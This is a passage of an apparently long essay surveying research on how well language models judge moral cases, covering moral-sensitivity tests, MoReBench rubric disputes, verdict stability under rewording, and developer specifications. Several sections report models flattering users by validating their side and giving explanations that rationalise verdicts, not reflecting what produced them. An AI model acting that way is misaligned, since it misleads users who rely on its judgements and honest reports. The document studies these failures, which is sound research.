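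Reasonableness also gives a verdict less support than accuracy would. If "It was wrong" and "It was regrettable but justified" are both within the acceptable range, a model could give either and pass. The daughter would then know that the model's verdict wasn't absurd, but she would have no reason yet to prefer it to the opposite verdict. That reason must come mostly from the second characteristic. Of the 69 studies, 27 assessed the quality of models' moral reasoning, but Snoswell and colleagues found none that checked the most important part of this characteristic, whether the stated reasons produced the verdict.

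### Finding what matters in a messy description

Kilov, Snoswell and their co-authors use "moral sensitivity" to mean the ability to notice the morally relevant features of a case, which people need before they can weigh those features. Most tests hardly measure this ability, because the people who write the cases have already picked out the relevant features. They leave out irrelevant details, choose verbs such as "steal" and "lie" that make it clear what is at stake, and end with a question about what someone should do. Readers also assume that a writer mentions a detail because it matters.

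The short form of the care-home case has the same defect. A real message from the daughter might run to three pages, cover the parking, the manager's new car and her brother's opinion of the food, and mention the change in night staffing once in the middle.

In two experiments, Kilov and colleagues gave models and people 12 cases and asked them to identify the relevant features, weight them, explain why each mattered, reach a verdict and say what further information they would want. Volunteer raters then saw pairs of answers, without knowing which came from a model, and chose the better one on each of these five tasks. The first experiment used published cases and 590 raters. The second used 586 raters and new cases, which had irrelevant details added and no morally loaded words. It also included answers from professional philosophers.

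The researchers analysed the choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each contestant a score based on its wins and losses. If the human answers have a score of 0 and a model's answers have a score of β, the probability that a rater prefers the model's answer is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−β). For the task of identifying relevant features, the scores were as follows, with the corresponding probability in brackets:

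| Model | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 (58%) | No significant difference from people |
| o1 | 0.24 (56%) | No significant difference from people |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 (54%) | −0.14 (47%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 (53%) | −0.35 (41%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference from people | −0.21 (45%) |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference from people | No significant difference from people |

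On the published cases, no model did significantly worse than people on any of the five tasks. On the new cases, three of the six models were worse than people at identifying relevant features, and two of those were also worse at weighting them. The models did about as well as people at giving reasons and reaching a conclusion. Kilov and colleagues infer that ordinary tests overestimate models because the test cases already pick out the relevant features, which is the hardest part.

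The reversal is real but modest, since even Claude 3.7 Sonnet would still win about two comparisons in five. Unlike the published cases, the new ones were unfamiliar, lacked loaded words and contained clutter, and any of these differences could explain the drop. The human answers also came from a new group, and the researchers had picked the best of several for each case, which makes the comparison harder for the models than one with a typical person's answer.

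More troublingly, raters did not prefer the philosophers' answers to those of other people. Perhaps philosophers are no better at judging everyday cases. But perhaps the raters couldn't recognise a better analysis, in which case their preferences are a poor measure of anyone's moral skill, including the models'.

A later study, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, uses no human raters. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write thousands of cases and kept 1,000. The cases cover five areas of moral concern, such as harm and fairness, in settings from private life to public institutions. The researchers then added noise by putting an unrelated emotional or neutral story before the case, inserting irrelevant details into it, or placing it after an unrelated chat. Eight models listed the morally relevant features of each case with and without the noise.

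If the noise is irrelevant, a morally sensitive model should list much the same features with and without it. The researchers used a program that converts each feature into a series of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers. They matched each feature in one list with its closest counterpart in the other and averaged the similarities, giving a score of at most 1. Lists for unrelated cases scored about 0.61 on average, because moral language is similar across cases. Lists for the same case with and without noise scored between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the model. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but did not seem to change what they were about.

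This test works without anyone knowing the correct list, which partly answers LaCroix and Luccioni. Someone must still judge that the added details are irrelevant, which is itself a moral judgement, though usually an easy one. Two experts who checked a sample agreed almost completely.

The test is better at catching failures than at confirming success. As Kilov, Guyot and colleagues acknowledge, a model that always answered "harm, fairness and honesty" would be perfectly stable and completely insensitive. The average similarity can also stay high when a model loses the one feature that matters. Suppose a model lists ten features of the care-home case. When noise is added, it reproduces nine of them at a similarity of 0.87 but drops the manager's knowledge of the cut, whose closest remaining match scores 0.60. The average is still about 0.84, although without that feature there is no reason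 to call the letter dishonest.

The later result doesn't overturn the earlier one, because it concerns newer models, has no human comparison, and measures whether the models' lists stay the same, not whether the lists are good. It does make it less likely that irrelevant details alone explain why some of the older models did worse than people.

Both experiments used only text, as did all but five of the 69 studies that Snoswell and colleagues reviewed. An assistant in a care home, however, might have to interpret what it sees. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* describes EgoNormia, a test that uses video filmed from a participant's point of view to measure whether models understand the norms that apply in a physical and social setting. The leading models tested on it performed far worse than people.

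That gap matters because knowing what is valuable doesn't settle what to do about it. *Position* (2026) argues that moral tests in general have made progress in measuring whether models share people's moral priorities, but neglect whether models can work out what those priorities require in practice. For example, a model could rank dignity highly in a questionnaire but fail to see, in a video of a ward, that a carer should close the curtain before helping someone undress.

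### Scoring written analyses

Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues created MoReBench in 2025 to test how models reason about a case rather than which side they take. In their post *MoReBench*, Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) present the benchmark as a way to distinguish coherent moral reasoning from surface-level compliance. It contains 1,000 cases, with expert-written rubrics totaling 23,018 criteria. Each criterion has a weight, and some have negative weights because they describe harmful advice. Under a rubric for the care-home case, a response might gain points for asking whether the manager could have refused to make the cut and lose points for suggesting that the daughter threaten the manager.

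A model writes an analysis, and a second model decides whether the analysis meets each criterion. According to MINT Lab, the models in the original study met 77.5 per cent of the criteria on avoiding harm but only 41.5 per cent of those on logical reasoning, such as connecting considerations to a conclusion.

In June 2026, Menghang Zhu and Seth Lazar replied in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that these scores underestimate the models. An open-ended answer can't include every consideration its writer is aware of, so Zhu and Lazar asked models to write rubrics, as the philosophers had. On 100 of the cases, Claude Opus 4.6's rubrics captured 89.0 per cent of the content of the philosophers' rubrics, while its analyses scored 70.9 per cent. The difference was larger for small models. Mistral 7B, for example, scored 85.7 per cent for its rubrics and 54.1 per cent for its analyses.

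This is good evidence that models can list more considerations than they mention in an answer, but the small models' results make the finding less impressive. Mistral 7B's rubrics captured more than those of the far more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 83.6 per cent. Either this ability is common even among weak models, or a long list of standard points is enough to do well. In either case, the task probably doesn't test what distinguishes a good moral judge from a poor one.

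Zhu and Lazar also report that the models' rubrics contained 2.26 times as many unique considerations as the philosophers' rubrics. But 2,559 of the models' 5,748 unique considerations concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting a dilemma in a balanced way. If that category is excluded from both sets of rubrics, the ratio falls to about 1.6. The philosophers had slightly more unique considerations about consequences, harms and benefits than the models did (917 against 878).

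Their most important argument concerns the wording of the human rubrics. MoReBench's own instructions require criteria general enough for most good answers to meet. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public cases and rewrite those that it judged too specific, with Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewing the changes. The two models changed 44 per cent of the criteria, and every score rose:

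| Model | Score with the original rubrics | Score with the rewritten rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.1 | 91.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 74.0 | 91.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.6 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.2 | 89.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69.7 | 89.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.4 | 84.2 |

These results already leave little room for improvement, and companies have since released more capable models. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, nearly matches GPT-5.4 on both versions, so MoReBench may no longer separate strong models from weak ones.

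Some of the original criteria were probably unfair. A criterion that requires an answer to be both "suitable and humane" tests two things, and an answer that meets only one gets no credit. But a criterion may be demanding for a good reason. "Mentions what the manager knew" is easier to meet than "Explains how what the manager knew affects whether the letter was dishonest", and only the second tests whether the model can use the fact. Rewriting criteria like the second into criteria like the first would raise scores by making the test easier.

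Models also did the rewriting, the reviewing and the scoring. Lazar's other 2026 paper, with Kilov and Guyot, compares using models to judge one another's moral sensitivity to having students mark each other's homework. The comparison applies less strongly here, because the judge worked from human criteria and Zhu and Lazar checked the results with several models.

Nobody in this dispute has shown how well people would do on the same task. The models' original scores would look excellent if philosophers writing open-ended analyses under the same conditions scored 70 per cent on other philosophers' rubrics, but poor if they scored 95 per cent. Without that comparison, neither a score of 70 per cent nor one of 90 per cent shows whether models reason about morality as well as people do.

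### What a high score would warrant

A model's test score can warrant trust in a type of claim if the test cases resemble the claims people will rely on. Suppose an inspectorate has 30 closed cases about letters from care homes to families, in which later evidence established what each manager knew. Testers give a model only what the families knew at the time and ask whether each letter was dishonest, allowing it to answer that it can't tell. If the model makes no mistakes, that is useful evidence that it applies "dishonest" correctly in such disputes. But a model that errs one time in ten would still get through 30 cases without a mistake about 4 per cent of the time, so the result doesn't prove that the model is nearly perfect.

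Closed cases may also be easier than open ones. Inspectors can settle a case when somebody kept the emails, but the daughter may be asking a model because nobody kept them in hers. A similar test for "callous" would need evidence of what managers cared about, which is rarer. For "wrong", the inspectorate could supply only its own verdicts, so a good score would warrant the claim that the model judges as the inspectorate does, and the daughter would have to decide how much weight to give that.

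A model's record on similar cases gives the daughter a starting point for trusting a single claim, much as a doctor's record gives a patient a reason to take a diagnosis seriously. She could replace the guess of 0.90 for the moral premise about the letter with a measured rate of agreement. But the probability that this letter was wrong would still depend on whether the manager knew about the cut, which no benchmark includes. The record would also be misleading if this case had an unusual feature that the test cases lacked, such as a police request for the letter.

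A high score on MoReBench shows that a model's analyses usually include what philosophers look for. That reflects the quality of the writing and doesn't by itself support either kind of trust. Two models could raise the same considerations about the manager and receive similar scores, but reach opposite verdicts. The daughter can still use such an analysis as a checklist. If it includes the question of whether the manager could have refused to make the cut, and she hadn't thought of that, she can see for herself why it matters and find out the answer.

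## Tests of whether a model's moral judgements are stable and coherent

Suppose the daughter asks a model twice whether the manager's letter was wrong, labelling the possible answers "1" and "2" the first time and "A" and "B" the second. If the model answers that the letter was wrong the first time but not the second, the difference came from either the labels or chance, because nothing else changed. There may still be good reasons to judge the letter wrong, but the model's first answer wasn't based on them.

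If a model gives different verdicts on two tellings of the same case, that is a reason to doubt its verdicts on other cases too. Assuming each case has one right verdict, at least one of the two conflicting verdicts must be wrong. If a share f of cases flip in this way, the model's average accuracy over the two tellings can't exceed 1 − f/2, so a flip rate of 24 per cent limits accuracy to 88 per cent. A flip rate of zero doesn't show that the verdicts are right, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

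Stability can mean three things, which Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* calls consistency, robustness and coherence. "Repeatability" is a clearer name for consistency.

| Property | What changes in the care-home case | What the verdicts should do |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Nothing, because the daughter sends the same message again | Stay the same |
| Robustness | The letter arrives on a Tuesday instead of a Monday | Stay the same |
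| Coherence | The manager tells the families about the cut, or hides a broken fire alarm instead | Differ only where the reasons differ |

Of the 69 studies that Snoswell and colleagues reviewed, 28 measured whether models judged similar cases or repeated questions alike.

### Asking again and changing the wording

Models usually choose each word partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently each time. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Tom van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva gave four models 2,939 Reddit posts asking for moral verdicts. GPT-4.1 reached the same verdict three times in a row on 96.1 per cent of posts, and DeepSeek V3 did so on 86.6 per cent.

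Taking the majority of several answers makes a verdict more repeatable. If 70 per cent of a model's answers condemn the letter, the majority of eleven answers will condemn it about 92 per cent of the time. Lazar wonders whether the majority or the single answer then counts as the model's view. The split would be more useful to the daughter than either answer, because it suggests that the case is a close one for the model.

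Rewording is a harder test. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025), Soyoung Oh and Vera Demberg gave four open models 50,000 Moral Machine dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, using 16 formats. Some formats swapped the two options, some changed the punctuation between sections, and some replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". As a control, they used clear-cut cases in which one option killed people and the other spared them.

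| Model | Answers that changed with the new labels alone | Same answer in all 16 formats | Clear-cut cases answered correctly in all 16 formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.19% | 0% | 4.03% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.33% | 0.01% | 27.35% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.39% | 1.28% | 22.85% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.80% | 12.61% | 64.52% |

With the "Case" labels, Llama 3.1 70B got over 99 per cent of the clear-cut cases right on average, so it could follow the instructions. But Oh and Demberg conclude that it can't weigh conflicting moral considerations.

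That conclusion goes a little too far, because some flips may show only that a model had no preference. Llama 3.1 70B's answers changed in about 16 per cent of comparisons when the two groups differed only in whether they were people or pets, and in 70 per cent when they differed only in sex. Someone who saw no reason to save a man rather than a woman, but had to pick one, might also take whichever came first. Neither that person nor the model would be warranted in saying that the man should die. Llama 2 13B mostly declined to choose, which Oh and Demberg consider the better response, but they excluded it from the results because it gave so few usable answers.

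They also found that a moral view reported in an earlier study was only a bias towards one label. In the dilemmas that Kazuhiro Takemoto published in 2024, the first option, "Case 1", spared the elderly in about three-quarters of the choices between old and young, so a model that tended to pick "Case 1" appeared to favour old people.

### When somebody else tells the story

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. They had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrite the Reddit posts while keeping the conflict the same. They also varied how they asked for the verdict, on a smaller sample.

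| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (disagreement across three runs) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A remark that might sway the judge | 10.8% |
| The narrator's point of view | 24.3% |
| The model had to explain before giving its verdict | 22.8% |
| The instructions moved to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| No instructions, only the story | 55.0% |

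Trivial edits made no more difference on average than asking again, but changing the narrator's point of view made a large difference. Some of those changes in verdict may be reasonable, because a first-person account comes from an interested party, whereas one about "the main person" sounds impartial. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also acknowledge that rewriting can change how deliberate an act seems. Many changes were minor, such as from "the other person was at fault" to "nobody was". Across all the rewritten posts, 12.4 per cent of verdicts changed. In 58 per cent of those cases, or about 7 per cent of all verdicts, the change reversed whether the writer was judged to blame.

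The last row is the most relevant to the daughter, because she would simply tell her story. The models blamed the writer alone in 38.2 per cent of cases when they had to choose a verdict, but in 9.2 per cent when they got only the story. In about a fifth of the story-only cases they gave no verdict. Another model had to infer these story-only results from ordinary prose, and two people who checked a sample agreed on the exact category only about two-thirds of the time, though they agreed 88.7 per cent of the time on whether an answer blamed the writer.

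Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with its user. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, independently judged the actions described in Reddit posts and also replied to the people who wrote them. Models that had judged an action wrong often didn't say so to the person who had done it. If the manager described the letter to one of these models, a sympathetic reply would be poor evidence that the model would excuse the letter when judging it independently.

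Comparisons with human judgements of the same posts give similar results. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite research by Myra Cheng and colleagues in which, in nearly half of the Reddit cases, models affirmed whichever side of the conflict they were given. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracked a small open model, SmolLM3, through its training, using posts whose writers Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong. The model validated the writer in 4.7 per cent of replies before engineers fine-tuned it on sample answers, 62.0 per cent afterwards, and 52.1 per cent after further training on preferences between answers. For this model, the sample answers therefore seem more responsible for the validation than the graders' preferences. Not all of this validation is flattery, because a reply can validate someone's feelings and still tell them they were wrong.

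A model can also flatter a user by leaving other people out of its answer. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared how a sycophantic model and a non-sycophantic one discussed users' personal conflicts. The sycophantic model mentioned the other person less often and was much less likely to prompt users to consider that person's point of view. A model could similarly flatter the manager without praising them, by discussing budgets and never mentioning the residents.

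The four models in Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study blamed a post's writer slightly more often when the post included a line such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here", so they didn't simply believe what narrators said about themselves. How much a question's wording sways a model varies between models and tasks. *SWAY* (2026) scores how much more a model agrees with a view when the question nudges it towards that view than when the question nudges it away, so zero means the nudge had no effect. On Reddit dilemmas, the averages for six models ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet to 0.52 for Mistral. Mistral's average was 1.35 when it had to say which of two answers was better.

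A model's moral judgements should change in response to relevant new evidence. The model should reconsider "callous" if the daughter learns that head office imposed the cut, but it shouldn't become more certain if she only repeats that she is angry. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) applies this distinction to eight models. It first records each model's own judgement of a dilemma, then traces how that judgement changes under different kinds of disagreement. Some of the remarks in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's rewritten posts, such as a writer's admission of having reacted this way before, were also evidence, so a changed verdict wasn't always a failure.

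Newer models' moral judgements aren't clearly more stable. Llama 3.1 70B withstood rewording better than its smaller predecessors, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were among the models whose verdicts shifted when they addressed the user. *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026), which tested models that process both images and text, found that neither newer nor larger versions were consistently more robust. The larger Qwen models were sometimes more likely to give in when users said their judgement was wrong. Companies have since released more capable systems, and these results don't show whether those systems have the same problem.

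### Whether judgements of different cases fit together

A model can give stable answers to individual questions that are inconsistent with one another. For example, it might rate honesty as extremely important but see little wrong with the manager's letter. MINT Lab describes a 2024 study in which GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 first rated abstract values and then judged concrete violations of them. The ratings explained between 1 and 10 per cent of the variation in the models' judgements, compared with 17 to 38 per cent for people.

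The best-known claim that models have coherent values comes from a 2025 study by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues. They had models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes and found that a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes, described the choices well. The preferences were mostly transitive, so a model that preferred A to B and B to C usually preferred A to C. Larger and more capable models were more coherent, so Mazeika and colleagues concluded that values emerge as models grow.

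Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. They wanted to know whether the preferences extend to new variations. Their method has four steps:

1. Take a statement from the earlier study and identify the feature that makes it attractive or unattractive.
2. Make it the fourth rung of a seven-rung ladder, with three worse versions below it and three better ones above. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the versions, people reviewed them, and checks by GPT-5.5 reduced 146 ladders to 100.
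3. Compare every rung with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each, reversing the order of the two options in half of the trials.
4. For each ladder and comparison statement, check whether the share of trials the rung wins ever falls as the rungs get better.

The score is the percentage of these seven-point curves that never fall. Each model produces 3,000 curves, so a score of 70 per cent means that 2,100 passed.

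Suppose a ladder runs from "Residents of a care home almost never get help at night" to "Residents always get prompt and gentle help at night", and the comparison statement is "A town opens a new museum". A model might produce these results:

| Rung | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins out of 20 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 18 |
| Win rate | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

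The curve fails because the fourth rung describes better care than the third but is chosen over the museum less often, at a rate of 0.40 against 0.45, a difference of one choice in 20. The model still prefers the museum to both rungs more often than not, so it hasn't contradicted itself outright. If the rates had been 0.55 for the third rung and 0.45 for the fourth, it would have preferred the third rung to the museum and the museum to the fourth rung. Since models nearly always prefer the better rung when they compare two directly, its preferences would then have been circular. The score counts both kinds of dip as failures.

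Ajayi and colleagues therefore also measured how close each curve came to one that never changes direction. For the care-home ladder, the closest such curve replaces 0.45 and 0.40 with 0.425 twice and accounts for 99.7 per cent of the variation. Real curves came close too, with an average of 93 per cent, but many of them failed the strict test:

| Model | Curves that never fall, reasoning off | Curves that never fall, reasoning on |
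|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

Reasoning before answering helped five of these six models. Larger models didn't always do better, since GPT-5.4 Mini beat the larger GPT-5.4 whether reasoning was on or off. But companies often train small models on the output of large ones, so comparing them is a weak test of the effect of size alone.

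These results weaken the earlier claim without refuting it. A rung's position helped to predict choices that the researchers had held back, so models do respond to how good or bad an outcome is, but they don't keep the outcomes in a strict order. A high score can also mislead, because a flat curve never falls and so can score well. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest score, but its average win rate hardly changed from the bottom of the ladders to the top. That would be coherent if the comparison statements were much better or much worse than every rung, but it would also happen if the rungs had little effect on the model's choices.

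Ajayi and colleagues report that models were least coherent about religion and personal freedom and most coherent about life and species. They suggest this is because models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. But the three categories contain only one, three and four ladders respectively, too few to support this explanation.

The ladders also test which state of the world a model prefers, not whether it thinks somebody acted wrongly. A moral version could have the manager's letter hide a greater danger at each rung, and ask whether sending it was worse than a fixed wrong, such as reading a resident's diary. Its designers would have to watch for rungs that change more than one reason for judging the letter wrong. For example, if the danger became so obvious that every visitor could see it, the letter might deceive nobody.

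### Whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

When a model condemns the letter "because the families couldn't protect their relatives", the daughter will probably assume that this reason produced the verdict. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what produced the answer.

One of Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's cases suggests that the explanation a model gives for a moral verdict can misrepresent how it reached that verdict. A man asked whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, since caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models said nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with a statement that he had done nothing wrong, three models blamed him. In the explanations the study quotes, the models called him paternalistic, or said that he overstepped and didn't respect her autonomy. But his behaviour was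 the same in both versions, so it can't alone explain why the verdict changed.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva go further and describe models' explanations in general as rationalisations shaped by the verdict. They base this on the finding that the explanations' moral vocabulary and confidence changed with the format. This evidence is weaker, because a faithful explanation should also change when the verdict changes.

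A 2025 study by Keenan Samway and colleagues, summarised by MINT Lab, tested more than 50 models on 640 trolley problems. Models appealed more to duties when they reasoned before choosing, and more to consequences when they explained their choices afterwards. Unless reasoning first changes how models decide, at least one of these kinds of explanation leaves out much of what produced the verdicts.

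Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily make verdicts more stable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, and 19.4 per cent of the models' verdicts changed with the format. In nearly half of the written reasoning they examined, the model did some checking of its conclusion. Where models checked in every format, their verdicts agreed across formats 37.9 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent where they never checked. Checking probably didn't cause the disagreement, since different models tended to check on the same posts, presumably the difficult ones.

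Cautious wording isn't a reliable sign that a model is open to other interpretations. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) examined 72 answers about ambiguous social situations. In 63 of them, the model used words such as "maybe" but still built its answer around a single interpretation.

Researchers can also look inside a model for the causes of its moral judgements. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites work in which probes identified the moral concern in a text from activity in a model's middle layers, but a model may not use what a probe detects. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) comes closer to identifying a cause, though it isn't specifically about moral questions. A user's stated opinion left a distinct trace in the models' internal activity and swayed their answers, whereas a claim to expertise had almost no effect on either. If moral answers work the same way, a user's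 remark that "I think he's callous" could influence the verdict without appearing in the model's explanation. Researchers could test this by suppressing that trace and checking whether the verdict changes.

The daughter can use a simpler test to check whether the model relied on the reason it gave. If it says the letter was wrong because the families couldn't protect their relatives, she can add that every family had already heard about the cut from a carer. If the model keeps its verdict but switches to another reason, it may not have relied on the first one. But it may also have had two good reasons from the start, so she would need to remove both before concluding that neither mattered.

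### Whether people are any better

People's moral judgements are unstable too. Tversky and Kahneman's disease experiment showed that a change of wording can easily reverse a choice, and few people could complete 3,000 seven-rung ladders without an error. It may therefore seem unfair to treat a model's moral claims as unwarranted because of a failing that everybody shares.

Lazar replies that other things keep human incoherence in check, including institutions that hold people to account, informal pressure from others, and people's own moral psychology. An inspector who condemned one manager and excused another for the same letter would have to explain the difference to colleagues, and perhaps to a tribunal. He adds that human limitations shouldn't limit what we want from AI systems.

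Another, simpler reply is that instability defeats a person's warrant just as it defeats a model's. If an aunt condemns the letter only when she hears about it from the daughter, her condemnation is no better grounded than a model's would be. The objection shows that people have less warrant than they suppose, but it doesn't give models any more.

How models and people compare is partly an open question. Oh and Demberg cite research in which typing errors that don't affect people's survey answers changed models' answers, and in the 2024 study, models' judgements were less closely connected to their values than people's were. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva didn't give their rewritten posts to human judges, so nobody knows how many human verdicts would have changed. A fair comparison would also need people who had forgotten their first answer, since anyone who remembers it can repeat it just to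 seem consistent.

### Coherent and mistaken

Tests of repeatability, robustness and coherence compare a model's verdicts only with one another, so they can't reveal that the rule behind those verdicts is bad. Suppose a model judges every case by the rule that managers may hide anything that would worry families. It excuses the letter however often the daughter asks and whoever tells the story. It also excuses the nursery that hides a broken fire alarm and the hospital that hides an infection, citing the rule each time. The model could pass every such test, and its stated reason might be entirely faithful.

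According to *Don't Blame The Preferences*, models with only the first stage of training gave almost the same label to every Reddit post, regardless of its content. Their answers were extremely stable, but they weren't judgements of the posts. Even Scanlon's constructivism requires more than coherence. For example, families could reasonably reject a rule that lets managers hide information that would worry them.

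Ajayi and colleagues hope to use coherence scores as a reward in training. If a model condemns the manager's letter but excuses the nursery, training could make it coherent by teaching it either to condemn both or to excuse both. The score would rise equally either way.

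## How models' moral claims are made and received in use

Companies that make chatbots try to decide in advance how their models should talk about right and wrong. Anthropic has published *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values it wants Claude to have and which it uses in training. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published the *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how it wants its models to behave. These documents partly shape the answer the daughter gets when she asks about the care-home manager. What she does with that answer depends on how people respond to moral claims from machines.

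### What developers ask of their models

Both companies tell their models not to lie, but neither rule covers everything a model writes. In the January 2026 text of the constitution, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) apply the rule to sincere assertions, where they forbid even white lies, and exempt "performative assertions". The blogger thezvi, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, gives the examples of playing devil's advocate or another character. Claude can write that the manager was callous without vouching for it if the daughter asks for the angriest complaint letter possible, but the honesty rule applies in full if she asks whether the manager was callous.

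OpenAI ranks its rules by who can override them. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists "Do not lie" as a user-level rule and "Express uncertainty" as a guideline. Thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* explains that users can explicitly override a user-level rule, while a guideline is a weak default that even hints from the context can override. Someone who waives the rule against lying, perhaps to play a bluffing game, isn't deceived. But the manager's employer, who hasn't waived the rule, could be deceived if the daughter forwards the result.

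Askell and colleagues want Claude to divide its confidence among ethical views in proportion to the support for each, rather than adopt one fixed theory. Anthropic adds that it doesn't use "good values" to mean a fixed set of correct ones. Under OpenAI's revised rules, models should be open about what they know and don't know, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. An earlier revision, which OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date to August 2026, clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. That matters for a question such as "Why did the manager lie to us?", because the daughter has not yet established that the manager lied.

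Both companies ask for restraint on contested questions. Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. OpenAI wants its models to be objective by default. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer such a request from a guess about what they would like to hear. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who once described themselves as a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The good answer reports what supporters and critics think of it, while the bad one slants the news without telling the user. By the same reasoning, a model shouldn't treat the daughter's anger as a request for a verdict against the manager.

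OpenAI also limits how far a model may decide things for people. The October revision, in a passage thezvi quotes, warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of that regret as the user's decision. So a model could tell the daughter that she hasn't seen the rotas and let her decide whether to send her complaint.

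Anthropic takes a modest position on what moral words mean. Askell and colleagues use "good" and "ethical" in their ordinary senses, with whatever status the correct metaethical theory gives them. This lets Claude discuss the manager's conduct without first settling the dispute between realists and expressivists. But ordinary usage includes "lewd" and "chaste" as well as "callous", so a model that follows it faithfully also takes on judgements it may have no grounds for. The preference for neutral terms helps only when the model notices that a term is loaded.

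### Whether following the rules gives a claim warrant

The rules against lying resemble the belief norm of assertion, because they forbid a speaker to assert what it doesn't believe. The requirement of suitable confidence is closer to the justification norm. Following these rules doesn't justify a claim, so a model that says "It was wrong" with suitable confidence still needs grounds for saying so.

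A model's moral claims can be more reliable if it declines to judge unclear cases. Suppose a model considers 100 disputes, of which 60 are clear and 40 are unclear. Its verdict would be right 95 per cent of the time in the clear ones and 60 per cent of the time in the unclear ones. Overall, its verdicts would be right 81 per cent of the time if it judged every dispute, and 95 per cent of the time if it judged only the clear ones. Declining doesn't improve the model's judgement of any case, but it gives people more reason to believe the verdicts they hear.

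This works only if the model can tell which disputes are unclear. A model that withheld 40 verdicts at random would still be right about 81 per cent of the time. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's calibration by seeing whether it rained on 80 per cent of the days given an 80 per cent chance of rain. Checking moral verdicts the same way requires a set of cases that people have already settled on good grounds, so it is hardest to test whether the model is calibrated, as instructed, in the cases where the daughter most needs it to be.

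Anthropic wants Claude to avoid undermining human oversight even when Claude is sure that ethics requires otherwise, because training may have left it with mistaken views. The rule restricts Claude's actions, so Claude may still voice disagreement. But Anthropic's concern about undetected moral errors in its model gives users a reason to be concerned about them too.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world, found that they largely agreed with its rules, and changed some rules where they didn't. Such a survey helps to show that people can accept how a model talks about morality, but it doesn't support any particular verdict the model reaches.

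Written rules also help least in hard cases. thezvi complains that in many of OpenAI's new examples, several considerations support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do when its values conflict. The daughter's question could easily involve such a conflict, since honesty might require telling her that the evidence against the manager is thin, while care might suggest waiting until she is less upset.

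### The values that appear in real conversations

Anthropic and OpenAI both acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Saffron Huang, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude behaves with real users. They took 700,000 anonymised Claude conversations from February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer called for more than facts. A model then labelled the values that seemed to influence Claude's replies, such as transparency or healthy boundaries, and found 3,307 distinct ones.

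The values Claude expressed varied with the subject. It often brought up healthy boundaries when giving relationship advice, and accuracy when answering questions about disputed historical events. Claude strongly supported the user's expressed values in 28.2 per cent of conversations, reframed them in 6.6 per cent and strongly resisted them in 3.0 per cent.

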